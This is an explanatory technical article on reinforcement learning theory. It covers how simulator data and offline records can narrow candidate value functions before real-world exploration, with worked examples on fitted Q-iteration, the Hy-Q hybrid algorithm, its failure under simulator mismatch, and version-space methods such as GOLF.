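# Using simulator data to narrow the set of candidate value functions before exploring a real environment

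## Learning from a cheap simulator and a costly real environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A robot arm, for example, wears out with repeated trials and can attempt a task only in real time. Engineers therefore usually train the program first in a simulator, a computer model of the arm and its surroundings, where trials are quick and cause no wear. But friction and contact are hard to model, so a strategy that works perfectly in simulation may fail on the real arm.

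People commonly copy the simulator's best strategy to the real machine. A simulator can also help rule out candidate value functions before exploration of the real environment begins. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about exploration, develops a version of this approach in an appendix. The method uses a few standard ideas about decision processes, regression and sample size.

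### Decision processes and value functions

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step h from 1 to H, the learner observes a state s, picks an action a from a finite set, and receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1. It then moves to a random next state s′, with probabilities Pₕ(s′ | s, a) that depend only on the current step, state and action. Every episode begins in the same state s₁. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume the learner knows the rewards, so only the transition probabilities are unknown.

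A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its Q-function, Qₕ^π(s, a), is the expected total reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π. Its value function, Vₕ^π(s), is the average of the Q-function over the actions π would choose in s. With finitely many actions and steps, a single policy is best from every state, a textbook fact that *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from. The learner's goal is to find a policy whose expected reward in the real environment is within a small ε of the best possible.

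If the transition probabilities were known, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculating backwards from the last step. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits this principle to Richard Bellman, and the calculation uses the Bellman operator T. It takes a function fₕ₊₁ that assigns values to actions at the next step and returns values for the current one:

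(T fₕ₊₁)(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + the expected value of max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′), with s′ drawn from Pₕ(· | s, a).

Start with zero after the last step, apply T once for each step, and the result is the optimal Q-function.

Suppose an arm has two pushes to get a puck into a goal. After the first push the puck lies either near the goal or far from it. From near, a soft second push earns 1 and a hard one earns 0. From far, a hard push earns 0.5 and a soft one earns 0. The best values at step 2 are therefore 1 for near and 0.5 for far. A hard first push earns nothing immediately and leaves the puck near with probability 0.6. A soft first push earns 0.1 and leaves it near with probability 0.2. The Bellman operator gives

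- hard: 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- soft: 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7

so the arm should push hard. Now suppose the simulator has slightly too much friction, and a hard first push leaves the simulated puck near with probability only 0.3. Everything else is right. The simulated value of pushing hard drops to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and pushing softly looks better. A learner that copies the simulator's best policy will earn 0.7 per episode instead of 0.8, and no amount of further simulation will correct it.

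As in Wagenmaker and colleagues' setup, the real environment and the simulator here have the same states, actions, rewards and start state, and differ only in their transition probabilities. Each therefore has its own Bellman operator, T_real or T_sim, and the values these operators give for the hard first push differ by 0.15. The mismatch ε_sim is the largest total-variation distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions, which is 0.3 for the puck.

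### Candidate functions and backward regression

A table of values is enough for the puck, but it is impractical when the state is a camera image, because the learner will rarely see the same image twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a class F of candidate value functions, such as all the functions that one neural network can represent with different weights. A candidate f has one part for each step, f₁ to f_H, and the part for step h comes from a class Fₕ. Each candidate also implies a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value under f.

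Fitted Q-iteration is the standard way to pick a candidate from data. The data are records of the form (s, a, r, s′), and the method is the backward calculation with regression in place of known probabilities:

1. Set the value after step H to zero.
2. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, label each record from step h with r plus the largest value that the function already fitted for step h + 1 assigns in s′.
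3. Choose as fₕ the member of Fₕ with the smallest sum of squared differences from those labels.

If six of ten hard first pushes leave the puck near, the labels are six 1s and four 0.5s. The least-squares fit is their mean, 0.8, which is the same value the Bellman operator T_real gives, but computing it by regression doesn't require knowing the probabilities.

This works only if Fₕ contains the regression's target function. Realizability, which means that F contains the optimal Q-function, does not guarantee this, because the labels at step h depend on the function the learner fitted at step h + 1, which is never exactly optimal. The usual theory therefore assumes Bellman completeness, which means that T fₕ₊₁ belongs to Fₕ for every fₕ₊₁ in Fₕ₊₁.

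Adding functions to a class never hurts realizability but may break completeness, as Chen and Jiang (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. In the puck example, suppose F₂ contains only the correct step-2 function and F₁ contains the function with values 0.8 and 0.7. That class is complete for the real environment. If we add to F₂ an over-optimistic function that gives every second push a value of 1, T_real maps it to a function with values 1.0 for hard and 1.1 for soft. F₁ lacks that function, so the larger class is not complete. A bigger network, the usual remedy for a poor fit in machine learning, is therefore not guaranteed to help here. Wagenmaker and colleagues need completeness under both T_real and T_sim, so F₁ must also contain the simulator's incorrect function, with values 0.65 and 0.7.

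Without completeness, fitted Q-iteration can diverge even with infinite data and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the right answer. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, recount a 1996 example of this by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The example concerns processes without a last step, so the regressions continue indefinitely. It shows only that one algorithm fails, but Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability is too weak for any algorithm learning from a fixed dataset, even if the dataset covers the relevant states and actions well. Foster and colleagues confirmed this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Some further assumption is therefore necessary, though it need not be completeness.

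A scheme that discards candidates can also go wrong in how it estimates the Bellman residual, which is the difference between fₕ and T fₕ₊₁ and is zero for the optimal Q-function. Chen and Jiang show that averaging the squared difference between fₕ(s, a) and the observed label overestimates the squared residual, because the average also includes the variance of the labels. For a hard first push, the correct value is 0.8 and the labels are 1 or 0.5, so the correct function scores 0.06 however much data the learner has. A wrong candidate that pairs the over-optimistic step-2 function with a first-push value of 1.1 gets a lower score than the correct function, 0.01, because its labels are always 1. Regression avoids this problem by holding fₕ₊₁ fixed, which makes the label noise the same for every fₕ under comparison.

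### Why the size of the class matters

Take a single candidate and some measure of its error that lies between 0 and 1 on each record. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average over n independent records can stray from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

A learner that chooses among many candidates needs more than this, since it may pick the one whose average happened to be flattering. The simplest protection is a union bound. If each of |F| candidates has a chance of at most δ/|F| of misleading the learner, the chance that any of them does is at most δ. Putting δ/|F| in place of δ and solving for n gives

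n = log(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²)

records for an accuracy of ε on all candidates simultaneously. With ε and δ both at 0.05, one candidate needs 738 records, a million candidates need 3,501, and a million million need 6,264.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* stresses that guarantees of this kind depend on log|F| and not on the number of states. The logarithm makes it possible to learn from enormous classes, but it also means that trimming a class slightly saves little data. In the example, discarding half the candidates saves 139 records, and discarding all but one in a thousand saves about 1,380. A simulator therefore has to eliminate the great majority of F to noticeably reduce the data needed from the real environment.

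Still, log|F| usually multiplies the other factors in the bound. Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires a number of records proportional to C · log(|F|/δ)/ε², where C measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions that policies might visit. The main theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues requires a number of real episodes proportional to (d²H¹⁶/ε⁸) · log(H|F|/δ), where d is the dimension of a feature description of the environment and H is the horizon. The H¹⁶ factor makes this bound impractical for planning experiments, but halving the logarithmic factor would still halve the number of episodes required.

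Most classes in use are infinite, so log|F| must be replaced by the log of a covering number, which is the size of the smallest finite set of functions such that every member of F lies within a chosen small distance of one of them. The union bound then runs over that finite set, and the approximation loses a little accuracy. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid RL*, do this for functions that are linear in d known features, with weights of length at most B. The log of their cover's size is of order H·d·log(B/ε), so the number of features takes the place of log|F|. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) states its guarantee both for finite classes and through covering numbers, and the shortfall of the learned policy shrinks as 1/√n. Jiang and Xie caution that covers that control the largest difference between two functions carry over readily,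 but other measures of complexity are harder to use because the regression labels depend on a member of F.

### Offline, online and hybrid learning

In offline learning, the learner works from a dataset that someone else has already collected and cannot ask for more. The distribution of states and actions in the dataset is written ν, with νₕ for step h. How well the learner can do depends on coverage, the extent to which ν visits the states and actions that a good policy would visit. In online learning, the learner collects its own data by running policies. It can choose what to explore, but exploring takes interactions with the environment, and it has to find the rewarding states by itself.

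Hybrid learning combines a fixed dataset with fresh interaction. Song and colleagues named the setting in 2022 and built an algorithm for it, Hy-Q, which repeats fitted Q-iteration on offline and online records together. Both kinds of record come from the same environment, so they are all evidence about T_real and can legitimately be pooled in one regression. Simulated records, however, are evidence about T_sim. If a learner pools equal numbers of simulated and real hard pushes, its estimate settles at 0.725, midway between the simulator's 0.65 and the real environment's 0.8. For the puck, that happens to be high enough for the learner to prefer the hard push, but with three simulated records to each real one, the estimate would be about 0.69 and the learner would again prefer the soft push.

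### What a simulator allows

The word "simulator" covers several kinds of access. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, set them side by side:

- Online access: every episode begins at the start, and the learner only chooses the policy.
- A local simulator: the learner can also return to any state it has already seen and continue from there.
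- A generative model: the learner can name any state and action, seen before or not, and receive a sample of the reward and next state.

Real environments offer the first. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) observes that software can often offer the second, because saving and reloading the program's state is enough. The paper describes the third as used mostly in theoretical work.

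Resetting helps because a learner that can return to the same state can draw two independent next states from it, which removes the variance term that biases the naive estimate of the Bellman residual. Chen and Jiang note that algorithms with this ability can succeed with realizability alone. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a series of provable gains from local simulators with linear function classes, but notes that most algorithms are still designed to use simulators only for playing whole episodes.

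These results concern an exact simulator, whose transitions match those of the real environment. The learner doesn't need to explore the real environment separately, so the only question is how much computation it needs. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume less. Their simulator has the wrong transition probabilities, and the learner can only run policies in it from the start state. They also let the learner compute the best simulated policy for any reward, because simulated runs are easy to obtain. Reset access would let the learner measure residuals under T_sim more precisely, but it would not correct the transition probabilities, so the hard first push would still come out at 0.65.

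### Ruling out with simulated data, choosing with real data

The learner uses simulated data only to eliminate candidates, and uses real data to choose among those left. At each step it fits a function to the simulated records, then keeps every candidate whose mean squared difference from that fit, on the simulated data, is at most a radius γ. (In much of the literature, including work by Chen and Jiang and by Jiang and Xie, γ is instead a discount factor on later rewards.) Suppose three candidates for the first push of the puck assign hard and soft pushes the values (0.8, 0.7), (0.65, 0.7) and (0.1, 1.5), and the simulated records contain both pushes equally often. With plentiful data, the simulator's fit is the second candidate. The mean squared difference from this fit is about 0.011 for the first candidate and 0.47 for the third. A radius of 0.02 removes the third and keeps the other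 two, which recommend different pushes, so the learner needs real episodes only to decide between them. A radius of 0.005 would also remove the first candidate, which is the correct one, and a learner restricted to the remaining candidates could not recover it.

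## Combining offline and online data: the Hy-Q algorithm

Hy-Q (pronounced "haiku"), the hybrid algorithm of Song and colleagues, has no special exploration strategy. It always acts on its current best guess.

Hy-Q's main benefit is computational, because it needs only least-squares regression. Online algorithms with guarantees for general function classes usually explore optimistically, acting on the most favourable candidate that the data still allow. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic and act on the least favourable one. When Song and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to do either efficiently for general classes. Even with linear features, the bonus terms that optimistic methods add can be NP-hard to compute.

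Offline data are less certain to reduce the amount of online data the learner needs. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) constructs a family of problems with finitely many states in which the same policy collected the offline data for every problem. Knowing that policy doesn't help the learner identify the best actions, so it does no better than an ordinary online learner. Song and colleagues cite this work as evidence that offline data bring no statistical gain in small tabular problems, and they present Hy-Q's gain as computational.

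### The algorithm

Hy-Q starts with T offline records for each step h, drawn from the offline distribution νₕ, and with a value function that is zero everywhere. It then goes through T iterations:

1. Take the greedy policy πᵗ of the current value function fᵗ.
2. Run πᵗ in the real environment and add one new record for each step h to the online data.
3. Run fitted Q-iteration backwards from step H, using all the offline records and all the online records so far. The result is fᵗ⁺¹.

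The guarantee is for a policy that picks one of the T greedy policies at random at the start of each episode.

Every regression includes the whole offline dataset. Since the online data reach T records per step only at the end, offline records always make up at least half of the total. A more common approach is to train on the offline data first and then switch to online learning. The offline share then shrinks towards zero as new records accumulate, and the fitted function can become wrong again in states that the offline data covered, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Song and colleagues therefore advise reserving a substantial part of every update for offline records, however much online data the learner has.

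### What the guarantee assumes

Hy-Q's guarantee requires realizability and Bellman completeness, as fitted Q-iteration's does. Hy-Q involves only one environment, so F must be complete under only one Bellman operator, T.

The offline data must also cover some good policy. Write dₕ^π for the distribution of states and actions that a policy π visits at step h. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the transfer coefficient:

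C_π = max{ 0, max over f in F of Σₕ E_{dₕ^π}[ (T fₕ₊₁)(s, a) − fₕ(s, a) ] / √( Σₕ E_{νₕ}[ ((T fₕ₊₁)(s, a) − fₕ(s, a))² ] ) }

The numerator is the amount by which f falls short of its own Bellman backup along the path of π. The denominator is the size of f's Bellman residual on the offline data. If C_π is small, no candidate can look accurate on the offline data while badly underrating π. (The paper's appendix restates the numerator with the opposite sign, but the proof needs the version above.)

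In the puck example, a candidate might be right about everything except the hard first push, which it values at 0.65 instead of 0.8. For a policy that always starts with a hard push, the numerator is 0.15. If a quarter of the offline first pushes are hard, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.15²) = 0.075, and the ratio is 2. If none are, the denominator is zero and C_π is infinite.

A simpler measure of coverage is the density ratio κ, the largest factor by which π visits any state and action more often than the offline data do. C_π is at most √(Hκ). Song and colleagues state this bound without the H, but that version cannot be right in general. If the offline data come from π itself, then κ = 1, yet a candidate value function that falls short of its Bellman backup by the same amount at every state and step gives C_π = √H. So C_π can contain a hidden dependence on the horizon H.

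Hy-Q needs offline data that cover only one good policy, which is a much weaker requirement than in the classical analysis of fitted Q-iteration. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* that the classical analysis needs data that cover every candidate policy, while historical data often contain little exploration. The offline data for Hy-Q can even come mostly from poor policies. For example, if half the records come from an expert and half from random play, κ for the expert is at most 2.

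The next assumption limits how complicated exploration can be. Imagine a table for step h with a row for each candidate f and a column for each candidate g. Each entry is g's average Bellman residual on the states and actions that f's greedy policy visits. The environment and F have bilinear rank d if d-dimensional vectors Xₕ(f) and Wₕ(g), of bounded length, reproduce the size of every entry:

| E_{dₕ^{π_f}}[ gₕ(s, a) − (T gₕ₊₁)(s, a) ] | = | ⟨Xₕ(f), Wₕ(g)⟩ |

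The learner does not need to know these vectors. With finitely many states and actions, Xₕ(f) can be the list of visit probabilities and Wₕ(g) the list of residuals, so d is at most the number of state–action pairs, which is four for the puck's second push. The assumption is useful because d can stay small when the number of states is huge. *Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework, which covers nearly all the models then known to be learnable from a polynomial number of samples.

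For some of these models, Hy-Q needs a small change so that the learner follows its greedy policy up to step h and then chooses the action at that step uniformly at random. This multiplies the sample bound by the number of actions. The change is needed, for example, in low-rank Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities are inner products of unknown d-dimensional features. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the real environment is of this kind.

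Finally, Song and colleagues assume a regression oracle, a routine that takes any dataset and returns the function in Fₕ with the lowest squared error. Standard software can do this for linear functions because the problem is convex, but the assumption is idealised for neural networks, since gradient descent may not find the best fit.

### The regret bound

Let V_max be the largest total reward possible in an episode, and let π^e be any policy to compare with. Song and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

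Σₜ (V^{π^e} − V^{πᵗ}) = Õ( max{C_{π^e}, 1} · V_max · √( d H² T · log(|F|/δ) ) ),

where V^π is the expected total reward of π, the sum runs over the T iterations, and Õ hides constants and further logarithmic factors. The left-hand side is the regret, the total reward lost by not using π^e from the beginning. It grows only as √T, so the average loss per iteration shrinks as 1/√T.

If π^e is the optimal policy π*, Hy-Q finds a policy within ε of the best from

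n = Õ( C²_{π*} · V²_max · H³ · d · log(|F|/δ) / ε² )

records, offline and online together. Halving ε quadruples the requirement. Both C_{π*} and d appear, although offline bounds normally contain only a coverage term and online bounds only a complexity term like d. If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the regret bound still applies to the best policy they do cover.

### How the proof works

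Song and colleagues split the loss at iteration t in two by adding and subtracting fᵗ's own prediction for the start state:

- Aₜ = V^{π^e} − maxₐ f₁ᵗ(s₁, a), the amount by which fᵗ underrates the comparison policy.
- Bₜ = maxₐ f₁ᵗ(s₁, a) − V^{πᵗ}, the amount by which fᵗ overrates its own greedy policy.

We can bound both terms with Bellman residuals by unrolling the prediction one step at a time. Aₜ is at most the sum of the average values of T fₕ₊₁ᵗ − fₕᵗ along the path of π^e, and Bₜ equals the sum of the average values of fₕᵗ − T fₕ₊₁ᵗ along the path of πᵗ.

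The over-optimistic candidate for the puck illustrates the second identity. It assigns a value of 1 to the second push, whatever the state or action, and values of 1.0 and 1.1 to hard and soft first pushes. Its greedy policy therefore starts with a soft push. Suppose the policy breaks the tie at the second push by pushing softly again. The candidate predicts a return of 1.1, but the policy's expected return is only 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3. The whole difference of 0.8 comes from the soft second push from far, where the candidate predicts 1 but the actual return is 0, and which the policy makes with probability 0.8. A learner that runs the policy will therefore collect records that show the error.

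The proof bounds Aₜ using the offline data. Every regression includes these data, so a regression lemma bounds the mean squared residual of fᵗ under νₕ by a quantity of order V²_max · log(HT|F|/δ)/m, where m is the number of offline records per step. The transfer coefficient converts this into a bound on Aₜ of order C_{π^e} · V_max · √(H · log(HT|F|/δ)/m). The learner must keep using the offline data so that this bound holds at every iteration.

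The individual Bₜ have no such bound, because πᵗ may reach states that are in neither the offline data nor the data from earlier policies. Song and colleagues therefore bound the sum of the Bₜ. The regression makes the residuals of fᵗ small on the data from all earlier policies, so Wₕ(fᵗ) has small inner products with Xₕ(f¹), …, Xₕ(fᵗ⁻¹). If Bₜ is still large, then at some step Xₕ(fᵗ) must point in a direction that the earlier vectors hardly cover. So either the current policy performs about as well as fᵗ predicts, or running it produces a new kind of data. Song and colleagues call this an explore-or-terminate phenomenon, and it is why Hy-Q does not need deliberate exploration.

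In d dimensions, new directions run out. To count them, the proof keeps a matrix Σₜ, which is λ times the identity plus the sum of Xₕ(f)Xₕ(f)ᵀ over the policies run up to iteration t. The novelty of the next vector is its length as measured by the inverse of this matrix, so a direction that earlier policies have already explored counts for little. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool from the theory of linear bandits, bounds the total of the squared novelties by

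2d · log(1 + T B²/(λd)),

where B is the greatest length of the vectors. With λ = B², no single squared novelty exceeds 1. For d = 10 and T = 10,000 the total is then at most about 138, although 10,000 terms of size 1 would add up to 10,000. The sum of the Bₜ therefore grows only as √T. Combined with the bound on Aₜ at m = T, this gives the theorem.

### Why offline data alone can fail

A three-state problem, which Song and colleagues adapt from Zhan and colleagues, shows what the online data contribute. An episode has two steps and begins in state A, where action L leads to state B and action R leads to state C. Either action in B gives a reward of 1. The problem has two versions, which differ only in the rewards in C. In the first version, R gives 1 and L gives 0, and in the second these rewards are swapped. The learner does not know the rewards in advance, unlike in Wagenmaker and colleagues'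 setting.

Let F contain just the optimal Q-functions of the two versions. F is Bellman complete in both. The offline data cover A and B but never C. They cover an optimal policy, since going to B earns 1, the most any policy can earn. Yet both candidates fit the data perfectly. The candidates agree on B, and both give each action in A a value of 1, because they measure the value of an action when all later choices, including the one in C, are correct. An offline learner may break the tie in A by going to C, where it has to guess. Even infinitely more data from the same distribution would not help.

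Hy-Q recovers after one mistake. Suppose the first version is the true one, but the learner holds the second candidate and goes to C. It takes L, for which the second candidate predicts 1, and receives 0. The next regression includes this record, which the first candidate fits exactly and the second misses by 1, so the learner switches to the first. If it had gone to B instead, it would already have been acting optimally.

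Offline methods can also avoid these counterexamples, but only with further assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) observes that such counterexamples arise from a tie between actions and that assuming a unique optimal action excludes them. Song and colleagues object that this assumption usually fails when there are many actions or a continuous range of them. Zhan and colleagues add a penalty for straying from the data and a second function class, which must contain the ratio of a good policy's visit frequencies to those in the dataset.

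### Experiments

Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on two problems in which random exploration almost never succeeds. In the first, the combination lock, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the learner chooses among 10 actions at each step. Each step has two good hidden states and one bad one. In a good state, one correct action leads to one of the next two good states, and any other action leads to the bad state, where the learner stays until the episode ends. Finishing in a good state earns a reward of 1, while falling into the bad state earns 0.1, which encourages the learner to give up early. The learner sees the hidden state only as a noisy, scrambled vector. Uniformly random play succeeds with probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

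Both offline datasets came from the optimal policy. One contained nearly optimal runs with a few random actions. The other contained states that the optimal policy visits, but with uniformly random actions, so copying the actions would be useless. But with 10 actions, the density ratio κ for the second dataset is only 10, so the theory predicts that Hy-Q will still work.

Hy-Q solved the task from either dataset with 500,000 offline samples and at most 25 million online ones. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, failed on both. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that penalises high values for actions outside the data, solved the task from the first dataset with about as many samples as Hy-Q used offline and online combined, but failed on the second. BRIEE, then the best online method for this problem, needed five to ten times Hy-Q's total.

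The second problem was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with image inputs and very rare rewards. Song and colleagues added randomness by having the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. To obtain offline data, they trained an expert policy to a score of about 6,400 using Random Network Distillation (RND), an online method that rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar screens. They built an easy dataset with only expert records, a medium one with 20% random play, and a hard one with 50% random play. They compared Hy-Q with RND, CQL, behaviour cloning and Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), an earlier hybrid method that treats the offline records as examples to imitate.

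| Method | Offline records | Plays online? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Q | 100,000 | yes | good | good | good |
| DQfD | 100,000 | yes | good | weaker | fails |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,000,000 | no | good | good | fails |
| CQL | 1,000,000 | no | fails | fails | fails |

With any of the three datasets, Hy-Q needed roughly a tenth as many online samples as RND. This comparison leaves out the online play that RND needed to train the expert, so it shows the value of already having good data, not a saving over the whole process. The hard dataset is the most informative test because imitation is nearly enough on the other two, where behaviour cloning does well.

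The program that played Montezuma's Revenge also departed from the theory. It took single gradient steps on small batches instead of solving each regression, and it lowered the share of offline batches from 0.2 to 0.01 during training, far below the one-half that the theorem uses. In both problems the offline records came from the same environment that the learner later played, including the randomly repeated actions in the Atari game, so neither experiment tests what happens when the offline data come from a different environment.

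### What breaks when the offline data come from a simulator

The regression lemma behind the bounds on Aₜ and Bₜ assumes that, for every record, offline or online, the average label at (s, a) is (T fₕ₊₁)(s, a) with the same operator T. The offline rewards and transitions must therefore follow the real environment's probabilities. In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) name Song and colleagues' result among several hybrid guarantees that rest on this assumption, and note that imperfect simulators and outdated logs often violate it.

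Suppose a simulator with different transitions supplies the offline records. Let w(s, a) be the simulator's share of all the records for action a in state s. The labels there now average to

w(s, a) · (T_sim fₕ₊₁)(s, a) + (1 − w(s, a)) · (T_real fₕ₊₁)(s, a).

*Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this kind of weighted average for finite states and actions. The regression converges to this average, whose distance from the real backup is w(s, a) times the difference between the simulated and real backups. Extra simulated records reduce the noise but push w towards 1.

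The mixture may also lie outside F, because completeness under both T_real and T_sim guarantees only that F contains the two pure backups, not blends whose proportions vary from state to state. If F₁ contains only the puck's two pure backups, which value hard pushes at 0.8 and 0.65, the regression returns whichever is closer to the blend, so it returns the simulator's function once more than half of the hard pushes are simulated.

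Hy-Q fails for this reason in the puck example. Suppose it has 1,000 simulated first pushes, half of them hard, and its step-2 values are correct. The first regression estimates the value of a hard push at about 0.65 and a soft push at 0.7, so the learner pushes softly. The simulator is right about soft pushes, so the real data agree with the 0.7 estimate and the learner never has a reason to try a hard push. Even if it tried one in the first iteration, before it had any estimates, that single record would change the average of the 500 simulated hard pushes by less than 0.001. The learner therefore loses 0.1 per episode indefinitely, and its regret grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

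In the proof, Bₜ is zero because the candidate correctly predicts the value of its own policy. The failure is in Aₜ, which is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Regression on real offline data would remove the candidate's residual of 0.15 on hard pushes, but the candidate has no residual under T_sim, so regression on simulated data leaves it unchanged. Under the explore-or-terminate argument, the algorithm then terminates at the wrong policy. Reducing the offline share would not help, because w for hard pushes is 1 as long as every recorded hard push is simulated.

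If real records of both pushes exist, weighting the two sources can reduce the damage. Chen and colleagues study a fixed real dataset and an effectively unlimited simulated one, and bound the error by a variance term from the real data plus a bias term from the simulator. When the two datasets contain states and actions in the same proportions, the simulated data should get a weight of ς/(ς + ξ). Here ς is the largest variance of the real labels divided by the number of real records for that action, and ξ is the largest squared difference between the two backups. For the puck's first push, ξ is 0.15² = 0.0225. With ten real pushes of each kind, ς is 0.06/10 and the best weight for the simulated data is about 0.21; with a hundred of each, it is about 0.03. But this calculation uses the real backup, which the learner is trying to find, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities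 are hard to estimate in practice.

The size of the error depends on values as well as probabilities. If near and far were worth the same at step 2, the simulator's excess friction would not affect the backup. Liu and Long (2026) similarly point out in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* that selecting simulated records by how closely their transitions resemble real ones can miss large differences in return. They instead weight each record by how well its Bellman label agrees with the label that a model of the real environment predicts. The quality of the weights then depends on that model, which has to learn the real environment from limited data.

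### The full class stays in the bound

Even with offline data from the real environment, Hy-Q never discards a candidate. Each regression searches the whole of F again, and the offline records influence only which member fits best. The regret bound shows the price. Divided by T, and with m offline records per step, its two main parts are of order

C_{π^e} · V_max · √( H · log(HT|F|/δ) / m ) and V_max · H · √( d · log(HT|F|/δ) / T ).

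Unlimited offline data would make the first part vanish, along with C_{π^e}. The second part would not change, and would still require a number of online records proportional to log|F|. So in Song and colleagues' analysis, plentiful offline data remove the need for deliberate exploration but do not shrink the class that the learner must search using online data. To shrink it, a learner would have to use the offline data to eliminate candidates before it starts to explore.

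## Narrowing the set with data from the same environment

Some algorithms discard candidate value functions as data arrive. This is justified when all the data come from the environment in which the learner will act, because a candidate that fits the data much worse than the alternatives is then almost certainly wrong. The remaining candidates form a version space, sometimes called a confidence set.

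### The definition

Let Dₕ be the set of records for step h. The squared Bellman loss of a candidate f at that step is

Lₕ(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) = the sum over (s, a, r, s′) in Dₕ of [ fₕ(s, a) − r − max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]².

The version space contains every f in F that satisfies, at every step h,

Lₕ(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) ≤ (min over g in Fₕ of Lₕ(g, fₕ₊₁)) + β.

The minimum is the loss of the best regression on the same labels, and comparing f's loss with it cancels the label noise. The threshold β allows for sampling error. In *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) set β proportional to log(|F|NH/δ) for N episodes and replace |F| with a covering number if the class is infinite.

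One candidate for the puck is right about everything except the hard first push, which it values at 0.65 instead of 0.8. Each recorded hard push adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its excess loss on average. With β = 4.5, about 200 hard pushes would remove this candidate, but no number of soft first pushes would. Because the loss is summed over records, a candidate stays in the set only if its average excess loss over n records is at most β/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

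Realizability alone keeps the optimal Q-function in the set, because no other function can fit its labels much better except by chance. Completeness ensures that wrong candidates are removed. If Fₕ lacks the function T fₕ₊₁, even the best fit in Fₕ is poor, and a wrong fₕ may fit almost as well. The version space then still contains the optimal Q-function but may be too large.

### GOLF: acting on the most optimistic survivor

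Jin and colleagues' algorithm, GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), builds a version space from online data alone. It starts with the whole of F and repeats three steps:

1. From the current version space, choose the candidate that predicts the highest value for the start state.
2. Run that candidate's greedy policy for one episode.
3. Add the new records to the data and recompute the version space.

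Suppose F contains three candidates for the puck: the correct one, one that values a hard first push at 0.65, and an over-optimistic one that predicts a return of 1.1. GOLF begins with the third, so it pushes softly twice. Each soft second push from far earns 0 where the candidate predicts 1, which adds 1 to the excess loss. Five such records exceed β = 4.5, and they occur in 80% of episodes, so GOLF eliminates the candidate after about six episodes. The highest remaining prediction is 0.8, from the correct candidate, so GOLF now pushes hard. The candidate with the value of 0.65 is still in the set, but it does no harm because an optimistic learner only needs to eliminate candidates whose predictions are too high.

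Optimism also removes a term from the regret analysis. Hy-Q's proof uses offline data to bound Aₜ, the amount by which the current candidate underestimates the comparison policy's value. With high probability, GOLF's version space keeps the optimal Q-function, so the highest prediction is at least the optimal value and Aₜ is at most zero. As in Hy-Q, the sum of the overestimates Bₜ then depends on how often a new policy can visit something different from what earlier policies visited.

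To count how often this can happen, Jin and colleagues define the Bellman eluder dimension d. It is the length of the longest sequence of visit distributions in which each one reveals a new error: some candidate has average residuals that are small on all the earlier distributions together but large on this one. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, GOLF's regret over N episodes is

O( H √( d N β ) ).

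For problems with the small bilinear rank that Hy-Q needs, d exceeds that rank by at most a logarithmic factor. GOLF therefore achieves about the same regret with no offline data as Hy-Q does with good offline data. However, step 1 of GOLF searches over every function that satisfies the constraints, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that no computationally efficient method for this exists in general.

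OLIVE, a 2017 method related to GOLF, eliminates candidates by the average of their signed Bellman errors. Label noise cancels out in this average, so OLIVE does not need completeness, but it needs more samples than GOLF. *Eluder dimension* (2026) extends GOLF to loss functions other than the squared loss. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, given completeness, GOLF has low regret whenever some data distribution would cover all the candidate policies well. The learner does not need to know this distribution or have data from it.

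### DISC-GOLF: adding offline data to the set

Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, introduce DISC-GOLF, which differs from GOLF only in computing the loss on the offline and online data together. The offline data therefore help eliminate candidates from the start, although the published pseudocode still uses the whole of F in the first episode. DISC-GOLF chooses policies optimistically, as GOLF does.

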